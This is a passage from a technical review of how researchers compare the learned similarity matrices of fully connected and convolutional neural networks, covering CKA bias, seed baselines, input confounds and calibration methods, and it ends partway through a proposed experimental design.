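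This makes Aiudi and colleagues' Gaussian experiment a weaker general test of the two architectures. Their inputs had no edges or other local structure that could lead fully connected networks to develop local filters. It also shows a limit of theories that treat the data as Gaussian. In a smaller network, one such theory predicted the test error accurately until the filters began to localise.

However, the result needs favourable conditions. The one-dimensional experiment used 10 million training inputs for 301 units, or about 33,000 inputs per unit, which is far beyond the range where the theory of Aiudi and colleagues applies. The task also depended entirely on the local texture of the images. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks don't develop convolutional structure on ordinary image classification without special regularisation or pruning.

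### What remains of the contrast

Fully connected networks keep their initial similarity matrices only in some settings. With standard scaling and about as many training inputs as units, the matrix entries stay close to their initial values in fully connected networks but change in convolutional ones. Mean-field scaling removes this difference, and depth can make it undetectable with any score that ignores scale.

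The claim that the two architectures learn different patterns of similarity is better supported. In linear fully connected networks, the learned part of the matrix on the training inputs depends only on the labels, under both scalings and at any depth. In the convolutional theory, it also depends on which patches the inputs share. Nonlinear fully connected networks can learn this dependence too, but the clearest example required a specially designed task and an enormous amount of data, whereas a convolutional network compares patches from the start.

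None of these studies measured ΔK for both architectures under mean-field scaling, where both similarity matrices should change substantially. That would compare the architectures better than a scaling that keeps the fully connected network's matrix nearly fixed. Researchers would need to remove the label-aligned part of each ΔK and check whether the rest follows the similarities between patches.

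## What do comparisons of trained deep networks show?

The theories of how training changes similarity matrices mostly cover networks with one hidden layer or simplified training. For deep networks trained in the usual way, the evidence comes from experiments, few of which compare fully connected and convolutional networks directly. The most informative direct comparison dates from 2011. Later studies mostly compare convolutional networks with each other or with Transformers. They show that width, depth, shortcuts and starting weights can all affect a network's representations, which makes the effect of convolution hard to isolate.

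### Where do the classes separate?

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, measured how easily a simple classifier can tell the classes apart at each layer. For every layer they computed a Gaussian kernel,

k(μ,ν) = exp(−D(μ,ν)² / 2σ²)

where D(μ,ν) is the distance between the representations of inputs μ and ν, which the similarity matrix determines, and σ sets how quickly the kernel falls with distance. They kept the d eigenvectors of the kernel with the largest eigenvalues and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's error, e(d), is low for small d if the main differences between the layer's representations match the classes.

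In the earlier four-input example, the matrix K groups the inputs into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Of the two leading eigenvectors of its Gaussian kernel, one is constant and the other separates the two groups. If the labels match these groups, e(2) is zero. If the labels instead pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, inputs 1 and 2 have different labels but the same coordinates, and so do inputs 3 and 4. The classifier gets half of the inputs wrong, so e(2) is 50%.

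Montavon and colleagues used 10,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits and 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained three kinds of network with two hidden layers, stopping when the training error reached 2.5%:

- a fully connected network with 1,600 units per layer for the digits and 3,600 for the photographs
- the same fully connected network, but with starting weights from a model that had first learned the structure of the images without labels ("pretraining")
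- a convolutional network with 100 channels per layer, 5-by-5 filters and pooling that halved the resolution after each convolution.

The table shows where the classes separated, judged by the error with ten eigenvectors. The test errors come from separate runs on the full datasets.

| Network | Digits: where classes separate | Digits: test error | Photographs: where classes separate | Photographs: test error |
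|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | From the first layer | 1.6% | Only in the last layer | 48.1% |
| Fully connected, pretrained | Mostly in the last layers | 1.3% | Over several layers | 46.8% |
| Convolutional | Mostly in the last layers | 0.9% | Over several layers | 32.4% |

Label information builds up earlier in the plain fully connected network than in the convolutional one for digits, but later for photographs, so neither order is typical of an architecture. The images may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the digit networks used S-shaped units and the photograph networks used rectifiers. The photograph results also undermine a conclusion from the group's previous paper, *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (Montavon, Müller and Braun, 2010), which found that the best representations arise when a network separates the classes only in its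 last layers. The fully connected network did this on the photographs and had the highest test error.

The pretrained network is the most useful control because it has the same connections as the plain fully connected network, yet its classes separated at much the same layers as in the convolutional network. Different starting weights were therefore enough to produce this layer-by-layer pattern without convolution. The plain network also separated the digits in earlier layers with a higher learning rate, longer training, a stronger weight penalty or smaller layers.

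In another experiment, Montavon and colleagues trained the networks only to detect whether an image was upside down, then measured how well each layer separated the original classes. The layers of the plain fully connected network separated them no better than the raw pixels did. The first layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks separated them better, although the task did not require recognising digits or objects. Some of the convolutional network's advantage may have existed before training, since Novak and colleagues' kernels show that random convolutional features can already classify photographs better than random fully connected ones. The 2011 study did not compare its convolutional networks with untrained copies.

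### Similarity between neighbouring layers

The closest recent comparison is a by-product of work on making networks smaller. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) looked for the point after which a simple classifier could replace the remaining layers. They trained fully connected networks of 10 and 12 layers and two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by large fully connected layers, and ResNets add residual connections.

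To choose where to cut each network, they tracked the ratio of the variance of activations within classes to the variance between class averages. This ratio can also be computed from the similarity matrix once the labels are known. During training it tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones, and they cut the network where the direction changed. This removed between 35% and 94% of the parameters, usually with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the 10-layer and 12-layer fully connected networks were both cut at layer 5, so the two extra layers only added to the part that could be removed.

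When Sciandra and colleagues plotted the ratio against the fraction of parameters used up to each layer, the curves clustered by family, and those within a family peaked at similar fractions. This is a direct comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks, but the choice of axis may explain some of the clustering. In their fully connected networks, nearly all hidden layers have about one million weights each. In a VGG network, about 17 million weights connect the two largest fully connected layers, while the largest convolutional layers have about 2.4 million each. The same relative depth therefore corresponds to very different parameter fractions in the two families.

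Sciandra and colleagues also computed CKA between each layer and the next. The scores were often uniformly high, and in the fully connected and VGG networks the lowest score was not always at the cut. In VGG11 on CIFAR-100, for example, it was at layer 4, before the cut. The lowest score was consistently at the cut only in the ResNets. They explain that representations change gradually, and that they measured ResNets once per residual block, so changes within a block add up between measurements.

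The spacing between compared layers can affect CKA scores substantially. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees. Five such steps in the same direction add up to about 90 degrees, so a network could have a CKA of 0.95 between all neighbouring layers but about zero between its first and sixth. Measuring the same network at every second layer would lower the scores from 0.95 to about 0.8.

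High similarity scores between neighbouring layers are poor evidence that all the layers of a fully connected network do the same thing, because small changes can add up across layers. A map of all pairs of layers is better evidence because it shows how far they add up. Lower scores between a ResNet's blocks don't show that convolution changes representations faster, since each block contains two convolutional layers. The maps of two architectures are comparable only if both networks are measured at equivalent points, such as after every activation function.

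### Does the architecture family predict similarity?

Studies of newer networks find clear differences between families. *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) compared two sizes of ResNet with six Transformers. The ResNets included some trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), some trained on CIFAR-10, and some left untrained. Two of the Transformers were small image classifiers. The other four were DINOv2 and the image-processing parts of CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA, three systems that combine images with text.

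On 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Sirikova and Chan found that both CKA and Procrustes similarity were higher within architecture families than between them. The Transformers formed a tight cluster and the ResNets a looser one. They conclude that family is the main predictor of similarity, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' success in separating families. Sirikova and Chan show the scores for individual pairs only as heatmap colours, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

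The study's headline correlation of 0.882 is between the similarity of two networks and how well that similarity survives pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because similarity under light pruning is close to similarity without it. The correlation is also based on only 21 pairs of networks, and many of these pairs must have a network in common. For four of the pairs, CKA and Procrustes disagreed substantially.

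The Transformers had learned from different data and tasks, so their tight cluster is reasonable evidence that a shared architecture makes representations similar. The gap between the families is harder to interpret because all the convolutional networks were ResNets and none had the same training as CLIP or DINOv2. The most important limitation here is that the study included no fully connected network. Transformers share weights across image patches, so the gap between them and ResNets provides little evidence about the effect of removing weight sharing.

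An earlier comparison of the same two families gives a better idea of where such differences come from. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNets and Transformers, most of them trained on 300 million images. In the Transformers, early and late layers were very similar, and the similarity map looked nearly uniform. The ResNet maps were divided into stages, with much less similarity between early and late layers. In layer-by-layer comparisons between the families, the lower half of a ResNet resembled only about the lowest quarter of a Transformer.

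They then removed the residual connections from one block of a Transformer and retrained the model. The uniform map split in two at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before and after it. Accuracy fell by only 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The uniform pattern therefore depends heavily on residual connections, which fully connected and convolutional networks can also have.

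Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of locality. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which combine information from different patches. Some heads in the first block mostly combined nearby patches, while others combined patches from across the whole image. The features from the most local heads had the highest CKA with the early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the heads' range increased. This suggests that local connections affect the similarity matrix even when a network has learned them from data. The larger Transformers developed local heads in their early layers when trained on the 300 million images, but not when trained on ImageNet alone.

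### Why MLP-Mixer isn't a plain fully connected network

*MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes an image network that uses neither convolution nor attention. The network shares weights across image patches, so it does not supply the fully connected case missing from these comparisons, although it is named after the multilayer perceptron, another term for a fully connected network.

The network cuts an image into patches and applies the same weights to each one, as a convolutional layer with non-overlapping patches does. The result is a table X with S rows for positions and C columns for channels. Later layers alternate between two operations, which in simplified form are σ(WX) and σ(XV). The first mixes positions, using the same weights W for every channel. The second mixes channels, using the same weights V at every position.

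Hayase and Karakida (2023), in *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP*, rewrite these operations as ordinary layers acting on one long vector of S × C numbers. For the operation that mixes positions, the full weight matrix has C copies of W along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 64 positions and 64 channels, the layer has 4,096 units. The table compares this layer's weights with those of a plain fully connected layer of the same width.

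| Layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units | Nonzero weights | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Mixer, mixing positions | 262,144 | 4,096 |

The Mixer is therefore fully connected only in the sense that a convolutional network is, since both can be written as fully connected networks with most weights fixed at zero and the rest tied. Unlike a convolutional layer, it can combine distant positions in a single step.

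Hayase and Karakida used CKA to compare trained Mixers with trained networks that had randomly chosen connections and no weight sharing after the first layer. When one in 64 connections was present, as in the Mixer, CKA was clearly higher than with a dense network. The average score for corresponding layers peaked at an intermediate level of sparsity. This suggests that sparsity alone can make a network's similarity matrices more like the Mixer's, even if the connections are neither local nor shared. But the sparse networks began with the Mixer's shared patch layer and had residual connections, so they were not plain fully connected networks.

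In 2021, Raghu and colleagues included the Mixer in a preliminary comparison. Its layers formed two blocks, a small one near the input and a larger one after it, at every model size they tried. Overall, its similarity maps looked more like those of Transformers than those of ResNets. A plausible explanation is that Mixers and Transformers both combine distant patches from the start, but the researchers didn't test this and reported no numbers for the comparison.

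### Width and depth can change the map on their own

A similar block pattern can appear within a single architecture family. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the usual number of channels. In small networks, the CKA map resembled a checkerboard, because representations just after a residual connection were more like each other than like those inside a residual block. As the networks became wider or deeper, a large square of layers with nearly identical representations appeared, mostly in the later part of the network. This pattern, which Nguyen and colleagues call "block structure", also appeared in networks without residual connections.

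Whether the block appears depends on the network's size relative to its training set. When the researchers kept the architecture fixed and reduced the number of training images, the block appeared in narrower networks too. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, it appeared only at greater depths.

The block comes from one direction of variation that dominates the activations and passes from layer to layer almost unchanged. CKA weights each direction by its eigenvalue, so one large direction can hide differences in all the others. Suppose that 80% of the variance in two layers lies along the same direction, and that each layer spreads the remaining 20% evenly over 20 directions of its own, with no overlap between the layers. CKA is then

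0.80² / (0.80² + 20 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.997

although a fifth of the variance in each layer is unrelated to the other. Without the shared direction, CKA would be zero. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the largest direction from their networks' representations, the block almost disappeared from the map.

The layers inside a block add little to the network's accuracy. When simple classifiers were trained on successive layers, their accuracy hardly rose within the block, and deleting some of its layers had little effect. This may also explain the redundant layers that Kornblith and colleagues found when they made a network eight times deeper. The dominant direction differed between training runs, so even two networks with the same architecture had dissimilar blocks. Outside the blocks, wide and deep networks had similar representations at the same relative depth.

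Kornblith and colleagues found that representations were more similar between wider networks, and that this similarity levelled off first in the early layers. A low CKA between two narrow networks may therefore partly reflect their width.

This complicates a comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks, because the two are hard to match in size. Matching the number of hidden units gives the fully connected network far more weights, while matching the number of weights makes it much narrower. If only the fully connected network then shows a block in its similarity matrix, the cause could be its excess capacity. Nguyen and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so it is unclear at what size a fully connected network would develop a block. Repeating the comparison at several widths and training set sizes, and recomputing CKA without the direction of largest variance, would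 be a useful check.

### Turning a convolutional network into a fully connected one

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, avoided the problem of matching sizes by converting one architecture into the other. Each convolutional layer becomes a fully connected layer with copies of the filters in the right places and zeros elsewhere. The converted network computes exactly the same function, and its hidden activations are the same too, so its flattened similarity matrices are identical at the moment of conversion. After that, training can change every weight separately.

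The researchers trained a network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training images). They saved copies during training, converted each copy to a fully connected network, and trained it for another 100 epochs. For comparison, they trained a fully connected network of the same size from ordinary random weights.

| Network | Test accuracy |
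|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary random start | About 55% to 57.5% (the paper gives both figures) |
| Converted before any convolutional training | About 62.5% |
| Convolutional throughout | About 72% |
| Converted after about 20 epochs | Slightly above the convolutional network |

Networks converted late in training ended with about the same accuracy as the convolutional network, so the convolutional constraints were most useful early on. Even the weights of a random convolutional network were a better starting point for a fully connected network than ordinary random weights, although both fully connected networks had the same connections and could represent the same functions. This fits the 2011 result that pretraining changed where a fully connected network separated the classes.

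d'Ascoli and colleagues also measured how far the converted networks moved away from convolution. They divided the norm of the weights outside the original patches by the norm of all the weights. This ratio never exceeded 8% in the converted networks, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. The copies of the filters hardly changed either, so weight sharing also survived approximately. The few weights that did grow outside the patches formed faint silhouettes of objects. On their own they were useless for classification, but together with the filters they could raise accuracy considerably.

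The gradient and largest curvature of the training loss around each solution both fell by about a factor of ten after conversion, which suggests that the extra freedom led to flatter solutions. The main results also held for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and for the smaller network with the Adam optimiser.

The experiment is good evidence that fully connected networks can have convolution-like solutions that ordinary training misses. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* likewise describes these solutions as hard for gradient descent to reach. The experiment is weaker evidence about which property of convolution helps. Training a network that starts with equally sparse but randomly scattered weights would show whether locality matters or sparsity is enough, which is a reasonable question given Hayase and Karakida's results.

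The study did not measure hidden-layer similarity, and many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the similarity matrix. But its design is well suited to measuring this similarity. A researcher could convert a network, train the converted and convolutional versions with the same settings, and compute ΔK for each from the moment of conversion. Both versions would start from the same similarity matrix, so any systematic difference between their ΔK matrices would have to come from keeping or lifting the convolutional constraints.

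## When can a difference be put down to architecture?

Converting a convolutional network into a fully connected one gives two networks that start with the same similarity matrix. Most comparisons lack this control, and their networks also differ in random seed, width, accuracy or training. The measurement can also create or hide a difference. Researchers can test most of these other explanations by training more networks or changing the probe inputs.

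### Two copies of the same architecture

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues measured how much the matrices differ between networks with the same architecture. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and changed only the random starting weights. Test accuracy was between 84.4% and 85.9% for all ten. For each layer, they computed each network's dissimilarities between 1,000 test images, then correlated these dissimilarities for each of the 45 pairs of networks and squared the result.

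The first layers of two copies of the same network, trained from different seeds, agreed closely, but their last layers shared only 44% of the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.66. Changing the seed altered the matrices about as much as training on different images from the same ten categories. Agreement fell only to 71% in a seven-layer network and to 62% in AlexNet, where the first fully connected layer was the least consistent. So if the matrices of a fully connected and a convolutional network correlate at 0.66, the difference between them may have nothing to do with architecture.

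The amount of seed variation depends on the distance measure and on whether one compares single images or class averages. The 44% agreement comes from correlation distance, which ignores the mean and size of each activation vector. Euclidean distance gave 74% for the same layer. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average representations of the ten classes, agreement rose to 88% and 95%, respectively. The copies thus arranged the classes in much the same way and differed mostly in how they placed individual images within a class. A claim about class blocks probably needs fewer repeats than a claim about which images become similar.

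Depth matters too. In *Visual perception of liquids*, the first layers of 100 copies of one network had a CKA just below 1. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that common measures often disagree about whether deep networks that differ only in their seed learn similar representations. A seed baseline must therefore use the same layer and measure as the comparison it supports.

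Training several copies of each architecture makes it possible to check whether two networks of different architectures differ more than two of the same. Ten copies of each give 90 pairs within architectures and 100 between them. These pairs aren't independent, because every network belongs to 19 of them, so an ordinary t-test would overstate the evidence. A safer test shuffles the architecture labels among the trained networks and recomputes the gap between the two groups of pairs each time. With three copies of each architecture, there are only ten distinct ways to split the six networks, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, whereas ten copies of each allow 92,378 splits.

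### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two networks can also have similar matrices because both received the same images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have been much more similar than the two random networks.

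Cui and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of each matrix that the input matrix K₀ can predict:

K_corrected = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

Suppose that 90% of the squared size of each centred matrix comes from K₀, and that the remaining 10% is unrelated between the networks. CKA is then 0.9, although the networks' own contributions have nothing in common. The subtraction removes the shared part. (The corrected matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which Cui and colleagues set to zero before computing CKA.)

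After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the expected order. The 0.43 is still high for two random networks, perhaps partly because the sample is tiny and CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all of them did with corrected CKA, but with ordinary CKA either none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, at most 4% did with corrected CKA. This may reflect a real difference in deep features rather than a failure of the measure, because the networks were trained on different datasets.

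Subtracting the input matrix isn't enough when comparing architectures. In a fully connected layer with linear units, the expected matrix before training is proportional to K₀, so the correction removes all of it. In a convolutional layer with rectifiers, the initial matrix also depends on the similarity of individual patches, and some of this remains after the correction. The two corrected matrices could therefore differ before any training. ΔK avoids this problem because it subtracts each network's own initial matrix.

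ΔK can still contain a multiple of the initial matrix, for example if training enlarges all the activations. Two networks' ΔK matrices might then look alike only because their initial matrices did. Regressing each ΔK on its network's initial matrix separates this rescaling from the rest of the change.

### Few inputs and many units

CKA can be high even when two layers are unrelated. Suppose two layers each have N units, and every activation is an independent standard Gaussian variable. On q probe inputs, the diagonal entries of each layer's similarity matrix are close to 1, and the off-diagonal entries scatter around zero with variance 1/N.

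Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry, the diagonal contributes about q to the sum, and the off-diagonal products average zero. The squared size of each matrix is about

q(1 + 2/N) + q(q − 1)/N = q(N + q + 1)/N

where 2/N is the variance of a diagonal entry. The cosine between the matrices is therefore about N/(N + q + 1), and centring changes this little. With 500 units and 500 inputs, two unrelated layers score 0.50. As N grows, both matrices approach the identity matrix, so the score approaches 1.

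Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the formula for layers of different widths N₁ and N₂:

CKA ≈ √[N₁/(N₁ + q + 1) × N₂/(N₂ + q + 1)]

This matters for the Gaussian experiment of Aiudi and colleagues, in which a fully connected layer of 1,600 units corresponds to a convolutional layer of 25,600. The table gives the scores of unrelated random features at these widths.

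| Probe inputs | Two fully connected layers | One of each | Two convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

From these scores alone, a reader might conclude that convolutional networks have more similar representations than fully connected ones do. The bias is usually smaller in real networks because their activations are correlated, but it still tends to raise the wider architecture's scores more. It could also explain part of the rise in CKA with width that Kornblith and colleagues found.

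Murphy and colleagues showed the effect by comparing two convolutional networks with brain scans of people viewing 720 images. They then shuffled the images in the brain data so that its rows no longer matched those of the networks. Ordinary CKA hardly fell for the scans, and it didn't fall at all for a second type of recording, magnetoencephalography. A debiased version of CKA gave about zero for the shuffled data and a small positive score for the correctly matched scans. Only this version recovered the familiar pattern in which early layers resemble early visual areas.

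Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match, so its scores can be negative. The Pearson form of RSA also leaves out the diagonal, and its average over all possible shuffles is exactly zero.

Using more probe inputs also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets (2024)*, linear CKA between image models stabilised with about 10,000 images, while a version that depends mainly on close neighbours needed 30,000.

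Unrelated activity can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks (2025)* derives an upper bound of about √(k/q) on CKA when one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong noise spread over many units. Here k is the number of shared dimensions and q is the number of inputs, so with ten shared dimensions and 500 inputs, CKA is at most about 0.14. A low score between a narrow and a wide network could therefore mean that the wide network has the same features plus a lot of irrelevant activity.

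### Calibrating a score by shuffling the inputs

A formula for the bias requires assumptions about the activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate it from the data instead. They shuffle the rows of one network's activations, so that each image in one network is paired with a random image in the other, and compute the score again. After 200 shuffles, they sort the 201 scores, including the original, and take the 191st as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

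max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score. An observed CKA of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.86 becomes 0.29. The method works for any measure with a known maximum, and for CKA it closely matches the existing bias corrections.

Shuffling also corrects for searching many layers for the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, so their highest score will be higher by chance than that of two 2-layer networks, which have only four pairs. To correct for this, researchers can apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, find the best match again, repeat this with new shuffles, and use the resulting best scores to set the threshold. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? (2026)* uses this procedure for all its measures. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem.

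Calibration can change a conclusion. Earlier work had found that larger language models have representations more like those of image models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between the language models' ability and their linear CKA with the image models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured as the fraction of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models share. This fraction averages only about 0.01 for unrelated models of any width, so it would be useful to add when comparing layers with very different numbers of units.

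A calibrated score above zero only means that two networks are related in some way. Two untrained networks given the same images would easily score above zero, because the shuffle removes the similarity that comes from shared inputs along with similarity from any other source. Calibration therefore can't replace an untrained control or the correction for input similarity.

Gröger and colleagues note that when inputs are grouped, shuffles must preserve the grouping. In a comparison of trained classifiers, one could shuffle images only within their class. Every shuffle would then preserve the class blocks in the similarity matrices, and a score above the threshold would mean that the matrices share structure beyond the class labels.

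### One image can dominate the score

CKA gives most weight to the largest differences between inputs, so a few unusual images can determine it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculate what happens when one copy of a set of representations stays fixed and part of the other copy moves far away in a single direction. If only one of q points moves, CKA between the copies approaches

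(1/q) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where x is the original position of the point relative to the mean, and D is the effective number of dimensions in the data. For 10,000 images, a point of average size and D = 25, the limit is 0.0005, although 9,999 of the 10,000 representations are identical.

Moving a whole class has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original layer quickly dropped towards zero, while a single linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

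Researchers retrained a network to produce whatever CKA map they wanted while keeping its outputs nearly unchanged. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 85.5% for a version whose map showed all layers as alike and 85.4% for one whose map showed them all as different. Other versions had maps shaped like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with little loss of accuracy. In a similar experiment, they made the maps of wide ResNets look like that of a narrow one.

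Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular CKA map, so these results don't show that published maps are wrong. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But they also cite later work that traced the block structure in large networks to a few dominant images with shared characteristics. If such images affect only one of two architectures, CKA could be low even though both networks represent all the other images in the same way.

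A simple check is to compute each image's share of the squared size of ΔK, remove the images with the largest shares, and repeat the comparison. Removing the leading eigenvector tests for a dominant direction in the same way. If the difference between architectures disappears after either removal, it depends on a few images or one direction rather than the matrix as a whole.

### Probe inputs that make different networks look alike

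*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that the probe inputs can hide a real difference between networks. Its simplest example compares a system in which similarity depends on the distance between two points with one in which it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

Clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart and lie in different directions, with a cosine of 16/65 ≈ 0.25 between their centres. Both systems therefore separate the clusters, and the systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are just as far apart, but their centres lie in the same direction, so the second system hardly separates them. The correlation between the matrices is then low, although only the inputs have changed.

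Dujmović and colleagues then tried this with VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy on normal images and others on images with one added pixel whose location indicated the class. The copies trained with the added pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and performed at chance when it was absent, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects.

In one condition, the researchers chose the ten pixel locations so that classes with similar representations in the normal network had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the network from this condition and the normal one was almost as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixel locations didn't match the normal network's arrangement of classes. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

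The result also held for brain data. Networks that relied on a small white patch matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys as well as a normally trained network did. In a further experiment, the researchers placed the pixels by hand, grouping animate and inanimate categories separately. The networks matched human brain scans as well as a normal network did, even though the pixel locations had not been fitted to the brain data. This makes the problem more plausible in practice, because natural categories often have several features with the same hierarchy. The experiment doesn't prove that such a feature explains any particular published result.

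A confound in the dataset could make the similarity matrices of a fully connected and a convolutional network look alike. For example, if the bright images all belong to one class, both matrices will separate bright images from dark ones, whether or not the networks compare patches. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied datasets and using controlled experiments to rule out specific confounds.

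Image pairs with equal overall similarity but different patch similarities can test the effect of patches much more directly than a random sample of photographs. In the earlier example with U = (1, 1, 1, 1) and V = (1, 1, −1, −1), replacing V with (1, −1, 1, −1) leaves the untrained fully connected similarity unchanged but lowers the convolutional one from 0.50 to 0.32, because the two inputs no longer share a patch.

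### Unequal accuracy, width and training

Training changes similarity matrices gradually, so two networks at different stages will differ even if they have the same architecture. Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement between copies of All-CNN-C was highest after the first pass through the training images and declined as accuracy rose. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was −0.91. A network that has learned less may therefore look more consistent across copies.

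A more accurate network also tends to have clearer class blocks on new images, whatever features it uses. Stopping that network early can equalise the accuracies, but then it has had less training. A better method is to save copies of both networks throughout training and compare them twice, once at equal training loss and once at equal test accuracy. A difference that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come from a mismatch in either training or accuracy.

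Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each architecture. A convolutional filter receives a gradient from every position, whereas each filter of a locally connected network receives a gradient from only one, so the convolutional filter can move faster at the same learning rate. A difference in consistency could also come from regularising only one architecture by randomly switching off units during training. Switching off 60% of units raised the agreement between copies of All-CNN-C from 44% to about 65%.

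The two architectures also can't have the same number of units and the same number of weights at once. A fully connected layer needs 1,600 units to match the number of units in a convolutional layer with 400 channels and four 14-by-14 patches, but only 100 units to match its number of weights. The practical solution is to compare the convolutional network with fully connected networks of both sizes. If these differ from the convolutional network in opposite ways, size is a more likely explanation than architecture.

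### Can a score identify a known architecture?

These precautions would matter less if similarity scores could reliably identify an architecture. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether they can by treating an artificial network as an unknown brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and compared them with six candidates: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a Transformer and an MLP-Mixer. One candidate had the same architecture as the target but usually a different random seed.

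CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for the targets tested, although some other architectures scored nearly as high. Recording all the units widened the gap. Linear regression was less reliable. For several layers, including some in ResNet18, a network with the wrong architecture predicted the target best.

This task is easier than recognising convolution in general, because one candidate matched the target in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore removed the exact match, compared three targets with 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers, and tested whether the two types of candidate had different average CKA scores. The difference was not significant for one of 12 layers in VGG13, seven of 18 in ResNet34 and seven of 24 in a large Transformer.

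Most layers showed a difference between the architectures on average, but the scores of individual networks overlapped heavily, so someone who compared one convolutional network with one Transformer could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The candidate networks had between 10 and 30 layers, and each network's score came from its best-matching layer. Networks with more layers therefore had more chances of a high score, and Han and colleagues didn't correct for this.

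Photographs and realistic synthetic objects distinguished the candidates better than images of textures and noise. The researchers attribute this to natural image statistics, but the texture set had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in the others. Two unrelated layers of 3,000 units would score 0.96 on 135 images and 0.50 on 3,000 images, according to Murphy and colleagues' formula. The small sample could therefore explain some of the texture set's poor performance.

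A model can also predict well without having the right mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity (2026)* used an automated search to model a simulated zebrafish brain whose wiring was known. The search found models that were extremely accurate on ordinary test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli. Giving the search information about the wiring helped it recover the mechanism.

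Han and colleagues suggest replacing the overall score with a targeted test. To tell dense from local networks, one could check whether distant parts of an image interact in a unit's response, which they can't do in a layer with small patches. This test works for a single hidden layer, but in a deep convolutional network the later units also depend on distant pixels.

### A design that separates locality from weight sharing

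The best test would be to train five networks that differ only in their hidden connections. Each would have one hidden layer of 1,600 hyperbolic tangent units, with a separate output weight for every unit. The inputs would be 28-by-28-pixel greyscale photographs from two classes.

| Network | Inputs to each unit | Weights shared across positions | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | One 14-by-14 patch | Yes | 78,400 |
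| Locally connected | One 14-by-14 patch | No | 313,600 |
| Scattered, shared | 196 pixels from all over the image | Yes | 78,400 |
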